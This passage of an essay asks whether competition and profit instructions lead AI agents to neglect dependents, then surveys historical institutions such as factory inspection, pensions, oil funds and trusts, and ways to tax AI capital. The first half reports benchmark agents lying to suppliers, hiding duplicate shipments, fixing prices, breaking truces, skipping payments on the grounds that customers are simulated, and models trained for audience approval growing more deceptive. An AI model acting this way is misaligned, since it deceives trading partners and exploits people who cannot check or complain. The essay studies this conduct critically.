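Lying to suppliers seems to pay much better. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for but not been given, and the second supplier matched it, which cut the cost of each can by 26 percent. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount by telling one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", when it was also ordering from the supplier's competitors.

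Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, all three models tested in September lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to stop selling.

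Many of these lies came in solo runs, where the agent had no rivals. An instruction to end the year with as much money as possible was enough to prompt them, just as the pursuit of profit would be enough to make a chicken firm with no rivals cut back on care for its birds.

Honest agents can do well, at least in this test. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest solo average, $15,515. But a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93 percent as much. After fees the two are almost level, at about $14,700 and $14,300, and an owner could run nearly eight machines with GPT-6 Sol for what it costs to run one with Astra. An owner who chose on those numbers would pick GPT-6 Sol and get its lying as a side effect, much as breeders who select chickens for growth get lameness.

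Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned much less. Andon Labs found no case of it deceiving anyone, though it did fix prices. Most of its losses seem to come from incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and often left its machine mostly empty. But it also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as the ones Opus 4.7 negotiated, and its honesty may explain some of that difference.

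### Price agreements and broken truces

Agents in the Arena can escape a price war by agreeing to fix prices. Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel with all three of its competitors in early 2026. Opus 4.8 joined agreements when invited, and in one case raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In five games that Andon Labs ran between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and GPT-5.5 never accepted, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 finished behind both competitors. In another game it planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

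The July games had the most deals and the most betrayals. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six games. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol once suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Two months later, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

In principle, members of a cartel could spend their extra profits on their customers. Opus 5 took part in cartels in the same six games in which it paid out only $8.54. American chicken companies did not switch to slower-growing breeds in their profitable years either.

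The broken truces suggest that AI agents might also break agreements meant to protect dependents. The vending machine agents cheated on their price agreements even though rivals could easily check the prices. If the AI managers of the region's clinics all promised to employ a minimum number of nurses, it would be harder to spot a clinic understaffing its night shift, so the clinics would probably need an outside inspector with the power to fine them.

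Conduct changed quickly from one model to the next, sometimes for the worse. Between July and September, the Opus models stopped colluding but kept lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. The GPT models got worse over the same period, with GPT-6 Sol the first that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. Developers can evidently change how an agent treats the people it deals with, but correcting one kind of misconduct didn't correct the rest.

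### Profit instructions and simulated customers

There is good reason to doubt that an agent would treat real people this way. Its prompt states that only money counts and omits everything a human manager would know about the law and the company's reputation. TechRepublic mentions a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce people reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. Owners who want refunds paid might likewise only need to tell the agent to pay them.

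The other reason is that the agents often knew the customers weren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." Anthropic has told its Claude models that exploiting a mistake in a training environment is generally acceptable, but has warned them that such environments can be hard to tell apart from real use. An agent trained on that advice might treat the lack of a penalty for refusing to pay as a mistake in the simulation that it can exploit.

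Knowing it is in a simulation doesn't excuse everything an agent does. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization." An agent that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual, because it expects someone to read the results.

The agents' reasons for behaving well are also less reassuring than the behavior itself. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it was usually to avoid a penalty, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it did. If that is right, the people at greatest risk are those who can't complain,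 such as the resident with dementia.

### Training models to win an audience

The models in Vending-Bench are already trained, so the contest can't change them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied what happens when models are trained on the results of a contest. They had language models compete for an audience in three simulated settings, writing sales pitches for products, campaign messages for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played the audience and chose the versions they preferred. El and Zou then trained the competing models on the winning versions, and in one method also on the audience's comments.

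The trained models won more often. They also became more deceptive:

| Setting | Gain from training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

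These are relative increases, so disinformation on social media almost tripled, though the rate may still be low. Deception rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Simply instructing a model to pay refunds or tell the truth therefore seems less dependable once training rewards something else.

The audience in the experiment rewarded whatever messages it found persuasive, and it had no easy way to check their claims. A seller's model that happens to call a jacket waterproof when the product description doesn't may beat one that sticks to the description, and the next version of the model is then trained on the winning message. This process selects for persuasive messages, including false ones, even though nobody rewards lying as such. Buyers can't see whether the claim is true, just as people buying chicken can't see how the bird was raised.

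The experiment used small models and no human audience, whereas real shoppers may punish a seller who has fooled them once. It also can't separate the effects of competition from the effects of training for approval, because a single model trained on what audiences like might change in the same way without competitors.

### Teams of agents

A large AI-run firm would probably use many agents with different jobs. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks. The teams did better at the business goal but worse on ethics, even though developers had trained their models to behave well.

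Refusals complicate the comparison. An agent that declines a doubtful task scores well on ethics but produces nothing, so a team can score worse merely because it refuses less often. Fewer refusals are still a real loss for the people affected. If a company splits a harmful plan into ten harmless-looking jobs, the agents may not object to any of them.

One of the tasks resembles the situation of dependents. It involved trading off the cost of detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the number of cases missed. In a made-up example, a hospital's software can either raise 1,000 alarms a month and catch 95 of 100 cases, or raise 300 and catch 80. If each alarm costs $50 of a nurse's time, the second setting saves $35,000 a month and misses 15 more patients. The hospital sees the saving in its accounts immediately, but those 15 patients didn't buy the software and will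 never learn which setting it used.

The agents on these teams cooperated with one another and had no rival teams to beat, so the ethics gap is not evidence about competition between firms. If anything, it raises the separate worry that organizing AI systems into a firm could weaken care even without competitors.

### Shops with real customers

AI agents have also run real businesses, usually badly. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude a small shop in Anthropic's office in spring 2025 and told it to make a profit. By August, agents were choosing the stock, prices and suppliers for seven vending machines in company offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

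Early agents were more likely to be too generous than too mean. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Futurism reports that it had also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. This kind of generosity protects no one, because it goes to whoever argues best and stops when the business runs out of money.

The newer shops have leases and staff. The San Francisco store's lease runs for three years, according to Latent Space. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the account of a visitor who found the store without customers in September and losing money fast. The Stockholm café, where an agent called Mona controls the budget, had a better start, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Neither shop shows how an AI manager behaves under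 strong price competition, since Andon Labs can keep a shop open even if it loses money.

In the newest test, which used real money, three of the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each started five online businesses on November 30 with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Its largest loss was $503, from a business that sold same-day funeral programs and made two sales, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

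The models' conduct varied here too. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. Giving one is a much smaller temptation than avoiding a year of refunds, and three days is too short for many complaints to arrive. Still, the refusal suggests that at least some models act with more care when the forms and customers are real.

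### People outside the sale

None of these cases shows how competition affects an AI agent's care for people who depend on it for years. Everyone an agent could harm in Vending-Bench is a customer, a supplier or a rival. Customers can buy from another machine, and suppliers can refuse to sell. No one in the simulation relies on the business to live, and no one gets sicker months after it cuts spending. The audiences in El and Zou's experiment could choose another message. The sepsis task does concern dependent people, but it is a single piece of work rather than years of looking after someone. Medicare's WISeR reviews also affect dependent people, but the payment terms alone could explain those refusals.

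A closer test would be fairly easy to build from existing parts. Each agent could run a clinic with 100 simulated residents who bring in a fixed fee, can't move and never write emails. The test would vary whether agents had rivals for next year's contract and whether the fee barely covered decent nursing or left plenty to spare. The most profitable agents could take over more residents each year. If nursing hours fell only where agents had rivals and a tight fee, competition would be the likely cause. If they fell everywhere, as refunds did for Opus 5, the instruction to make money would be the first thing to change.

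## Institutions that have kept resources flowing to dependents

A care home's owner can tell an AI manager to spend more on nursing, then withdraw the instruction a year later. Residents would be safer with a claim to the money that lasts even when the people paying would rather stop. Factory laws, pensions, public funds and trusts have all come under pressure from people who no longer wanted to pay, with mixed results.

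### Britain's factory inspectors

Many of the first children in British cotton mills were paupers whom parishes had sent there as apprentices, and they could not quit. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day and told magistrates to appoint two visitors a year to inspect the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates appointed fewer visitors over time, visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the act's chief promoter, was one of the few who still registered. An act of 1831 limited everyone under 18 to 12 hours a day, but it had no procedure for enforcing the limit, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*.

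In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament acknowledged that mills had evaded earlier laws, partly because no officers were assigned to enforce them. It created posts for four salaried inspectors, who could enter any textile mill while it was running, question people under oath and demand records. Most mills could no longer employ children under nine. Once the act was fully in force, children under 13 could work at most nine hours a day and 48 a week, and nobody under 18 could work at night.

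The four inspectors could not watch 4,000 mills, and *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) notes that they began enforcing the act only after 1835. In *Inspectors of Factories*, the inspector Leonard Horner reported in January 1839 that most mills in his district observed the main rules fairly well, but that he had to prosecute many others. Near Bury he found a girl of 11 who had worked 12 hours a day for over two years, with a certificate that gave her age as 13. Her father, a spinner, employed her as his assistant. A parent would normally be the one to complain on a child's behalf, but he profited from her long hours.

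Historians disagree about how much the inspectors achieved. The inspectors' own counts show the number of children under 13 in textile mills falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) questions whether the fall was that steep. At the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire, the share of workers under 13 rose from 17.9 percent in 1838 to 22 percent in 1841, then fell to 11.5 percent in 1844. The paper estimates that British textile mills still employed at least 58,000 young children in 1851.

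But the law mainly limited children's hours, so the number of children employed is a poor measure of whether it worked. After 1844 a child under 13 could usually work only six and a half hours a day and had to spend three more hours in school. *The Factory Bill*, an 1830s article in the *Monthly Repository*, called the law a failure so far but reported that mills no longer made anyone under 18 work at night.

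Parliament was most lenient toward silk mills, where the rules would have cost most because the mills relied on children more than any other textile mills did. They could still hire children under nine and work those under 13 for ten hours a day. Local courts could be lenient too. A list of prosecutions at The National Archives includes a Burnley employer who paid a £3 fine for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates. The court charged him only costs on a second summons, "in consideration of the state of trade."

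Still, the rules spread from pauper apprentices in textile mills to, eventually, every manual worker in manufacturing, according to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1903). Some big mill owners supported regulation, perhaps because a national law also bound their British rivals and large mills could afford schools and extra shifts more easily than small ones.

### Pensions and older voters

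Pensions have probably lasted because workers pay into them for decades, feel they have earned them, and vote. Carvalho argues that rich countries built pensions and other welfare programs to head off socialist revolution. Fear of revolt may explain why Germany began compulsory old-age insurance in 1889, but it doesn't explain why pensions outlasted that fear.

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting US Social Security benefits for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea. Two years later the program was close to running out of money. Congress made retirees wait six months for an inflation adjustment, but the biggest cut, a rise in the full retirement age from 65 to 67, would not begin until 2000.

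Cash welfare for poor American families had no such protection. Its recipients were mostly children and young mothers, and they had not paid into a fund. The typical state let inflation erode almost half the value of its payments between 1970 and the mid-1990s. In 1996 Congress replaced the program with a fixed annual grant to the states, which has since lost about half its value. Racial prejudice and hostility to single mothers also contributed to these cuts, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of contributions or votes.

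Paying contributions doesn't give workers a firm legal right to benefits, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in future Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them.

Voters are also better at stopping open cuts than slow ones. In 1980 the British government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with wages and linked it to prices alone. The pension still bought as much as before, but over the next three decades it fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Since 2011 it has generally risen each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent.

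The choice of index would matter far more in a fast-growing AI economy. If the imagined region's output grew by 10 percent a year, a payment linked only to prices would fall from 40 percent of output to about 2 percent in 30 years. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) therefore want any basic income to rise with total income from capital. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower rise.

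### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent and puts the state's net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Since 2001 a spending rule has limited what the government takes out over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year, and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. By the end of 2025 the fund held more than 20 trillion kroner, about $2 trillion, so 3 percent came to over 100,000 kroner per Norwegian.

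This money goes into Norway's general budget, which pays for hospitals, pensions and everything else, rather than to citizens as checks. The rule isn't in the constitution, so parliament could spend more whenever it liked, but the main parties have supported the rule for more than two decades. Spending rose above 3 percent during the pandemic in 2020, as the rule allows in a downturn, and later came back down.

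Alaska gave its residents something closer to a personal claim on its oil revenue. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties in the Permanent Fund, and legislators cannot spend the principal. From 1982 nearly every resident received an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings.

Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska's budget went deep into deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the annual dividend from the state's oil savings, so residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Three current and former legislators sued. The constitution protected the savings, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend, like other spending, needed the legislature's approval every year.

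Since 2018 Alaska has taken about 5 percent of its Permanent Fund's value each year to pay for both the dividend and public services. A bigger dividend leaves less for services such as schools. In 2025 residents got $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The old dividend formula, still in state law, would have paid them more than $3,500.

Alaskans who received the dividend could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full. The legislature refused. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so cutting the dividend was easier than creating a new tax. Norway already had high taxes on income and purchases, so it could leave most of its oil money unspent. A fund therefore seems safer when the government has other sources of revenue.

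### Trustees for people who cannot bargain

A trustee holds property for someone else, the *beneficiary*, and has a legal duty to manage it in that person's interest. Beneficiaries can demand accounts and sue, or someone can sue for them. This makes a trust useful for a child or a person with dementia, who cannot bargain or vote effectively.

A federal trust failed many Native Americans for more than a century. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into plots, which the federal government held in trust for individual owners. The Interior Department leased out land for grazing, logging and oil drilling, and was supposed to pass the income on to the owners. It kept such poor records that it could not say how much it owed to whom. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders.

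The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, with about $1.5 billion for the account holders and most of the rest for buying up small, divided interests in land. Cobell's side had sought far more, but neither side could prove the true figure without the missing records. The government, as trustee, also wrote the laws, kept the books and faced other demands on the same land, and the beneficiaries could not replace it.

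A lawsuit led Alaska to restore a trust for mental health care that its legislature had ended. In 1956 Congress granted the territory a million acres, to be held in trust to help pay for the care. The state legislature ended the trust in 1978 and treated the land as ordinary state property. Vern Weiss, whose son needed care that the state didn't provide, sued in 1982, and the state's supreme court ruled in 1985 that the legislature had broken the trust. Under a 1994 settlement, the state rebuilt the trust with about a million acres, $200 million and an independent board. Its beneficiaries include people with dementia.

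The court that turned down the dividend's defenders in 2017 had earlier restored a trust for people with much less political power. The cases differed because Congress had granted the trust's land for a specific purpose that a court could enforce. The settlement still came 16 years after the breach, which is too long a wait for most people who need care.

### Trade and the size of welfare states

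All these countries had foreign competitors. In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron compared 18 rich countries and found that those most open to trade had expanded government the most since 1960, even though cutting social spending might have kept their costs down. In 1998 the economist Dani Rodrik found a similar pattern in more than 100 countries. He argued that trade exposes workers to shocks from abroad, so they demand more protection from the state.

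Country size is another possible explanation for the link between trade and government spending. Small countries trade more because they make fewer things themselves, and their governments cost more per person because fewer taxpayers share the fixed costs. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg showed in 1998 that country size could account for much of the link, though later studies disagree about how much. Still, the evidence counts against the prediction that open economies have to abandon welfare.

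The findings are worse for poorer countries. In a 2002 study of 53 developing countries, Nita Rudra found that globalization was associated with lower welfare spending where many low-skilled workers were looking for jobs and, like the Gulf's migrants, were easy to replace.

Open economies also changed whom they taxed. The average corporate tax rate in rich countries fell from over 40 percent in the early 1980s to about 24 percent. Revenue from the tax did not fall as a share of the economy, partly because governments removed exemptions and profits grew. Taxes on wages and spending paid for most of the welfare state, and workers and shoppers rarely move abroad to avoid tax. An economy run by AI would have to raise much more from capital, which moves easily.

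### What protected dependents

The factory laws worked better once they applied to nearly all competing mills and officers from outside the mills enforced them. The farm welfare laws had the same strength, but both sets of laws were weaker against competitors across the border. Mohseni's model likewise requires someone to reliably penalize AI systems that stop caring for people.

Timing also mattered in Norway, which collects its share of oil profits before companies can reinvest them or pay them out, and keeps the money outside the annual budget.

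Somebody also has to be able to enforce the claim. Weiss could go to court for his son, but Alaska's dividend recipients found that they had no claim a court would enforce. A legal right isn't always necessary, though. Norway's citizens can't sue for 3 percent of the fund either, but the political agreement they rely on has lasted so far, in a state that still needs their work and taxes.

### Taxing what people buy

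Several proposals would replace the money that governments now raise from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the largest share of output that a tax on labor could raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. Suppose ε is 0.5. If workers earn 60 percent of all income, the limit is 46 percent of output. If they earn 8 percent, the limit is less than 8 percent of output. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output.

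Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation toward consumption. A constant sales tax takes the same share whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also taxes existing wealth when the owners spend it. Replacing all current US taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Growiec and colleagues point out that such taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone an equal sum from the proceeds.

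A tax on purchases is hard for firms to escape because, like California's rule for pork, it applies where the product is sold. An AI-run firm that moved its computers to another country would still have to charge the tax to customers in the region. Rich customers, though, could move and spend their money elsewhere.

The bigger problem is that owners may not spend much. Once the region has grown rich, its residents' needs of 20 billion a year are only 1 percent of output. Residents get back any tax they pay through their payments, so the owners have to supply the 20 billion. The tax rate must be 67 percent if owners buy goods worth 30 billion, and 200 percent if they buy only 10 billion and reinvest the rest.

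### Taxing capital and computing

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to need a tax on AI capital itself once AI systems reinvest most of what they produce. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people strongly prefer a steady standard of living and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

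With capital of 1,000 billion, the 4 percent tax raises 48 billion in the first year and the 11 percent tax raises 132 billion. The lower tax leaves more capital to grow, and after about 14 years it raises more each year than the higher tax. But the model doesn't include the minimum people need to survive. If they needed 60 billion in the first year, some of them would starve under the 4 percent tax.

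Some proposals would tax computers or robots specifically. Korinek and Lockwood advise against this while people still do most of the consuming, because it would discourage useful investment. They prefer a tax on AI services that people buy for themselves. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that the case for taxing computing relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

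Growiec and colleagues expect software to become plentiful while machines, such as computers and robots, remain scarce, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the machines' owners. A tax on *tokens*, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use, could then raise a lot of revenue at first but little in the long run. Their ranking of taxes would change if software were scarce instead and earned most of the income.

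Owners can avoid a tax on capital by investing elsewhere. An existing data center, like a hog barn, is hard to move, but its owner can build the next one where the tax is lower. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this possibility because it has only one economy. Growiec and colleagues think that taxes on capital would often need international cooperation to work.

Governments have had trouble cooperating on taxing companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies, which include many of the leading AI companies, from the main cross-border rules. A country can still apply the minimum to profits earned inside its own borders.

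Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing its rent doesn't reduce its supply. Growiec and colleagues report a worry that such a tax would raise too little, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. How much that matters depends on how rich the economy is. Suppose a region's people need 20 billion. If the region produces 50 billion, 5 percent is only 2.5 billion. If it produces 2,000 billion, 5 percent is 100 billion, and a tax of one-fifth on that income would cover the need.

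Another plan would collect the money before anyone builds the machines. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that countries cap the production of computers and robots and auction permits to build them. Everyone would receive part of the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend." Inspectors could count machines in a few monitored zones more easily than trace profits through subsidiaries. But a country that stayed out could build as many machines as it liked, so the plan depends on most of the major producers joining.

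### Public funds and shared ownership

A public fund can also buy shares in AI companies. If a company moves its computers abroad, the fund still owns part of it. Korinek and Lockwood add that a fund works as insurance, because the shares should be worth much more if AI replaces most workers. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but people probably still have wages.

Buying in is expensive. To pay out 20 billion a year under Norway's 3 percent rule, the region would need a fund of about 667 billion, more than 13 times its output before the boom. If it saved 5 billion a year and earned a 10 percent return, building the fund would take about 28 years. It would have to start saving while people still had wages to tax.

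Foreign governments can block a fund's access to its property. Norway's fund, for example, was unable to sell its Russian shares after deciding to do so in 2022. A government that depends on AI companies' profits may also hesitate to regulate them, a conflict of interest similar to the Interior Department's.

*Universal basic capital* would give each person a share of capital directly. Growiec and colleagues favor it because it changes who owns the machines and because the payments grow with the capital. They describe a proposal by M. B. Garman under which large companies would give part of their stock to a public fund. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so it couldn't avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

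Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell these shares, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to better-informed buyers. When Congress created companies for Alaska Natives in 1971, it banned the sale of their original shares for 20 years, and it later extended the ban unless a company's shareholders voted to end it.

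Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, an idea that Korinek and Lockwood call a *windfall clause*. Such a promise is weaker if the company can change it. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limits in 2025, after arguing that it needed ordinary shares to raise money as its competitors did. The nonprofit instead received about a quarter of the company, which is a very large stake but no longer entitles it to all returns above a limit.

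### Rights to computing

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that everyone might receive a slice of an AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. If the region's computers earned 100 billion a year and its million residents had equal rights to a fifth of the computing capacity, each could rent out their share for 20,000 a year.

The value of such a right depends on how the law defines it. If the price of tokens halved every year, a right to a fixed number of them that was worth 20,000 at first would be worth about 20 after a decade. A right to a fixed percentage of the machines' capacity would hold its value much better if Growiec and colleagues are right that machines will stay scarce.

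The residents' claim would also have to cover a company's machines wherever they are. If it covered only computers inside the region, the company could move new machines across the border and leave residents with a share of the old ones.

A resident with dementia could not rent out computing power or notice a late payment, so someone else would have to do this for them. A clinic that managed its residents' shares could pay itself generous fees. A safer choice would be an independent trustee who had to publish accounts and whom relatives or a public advocate could sue.
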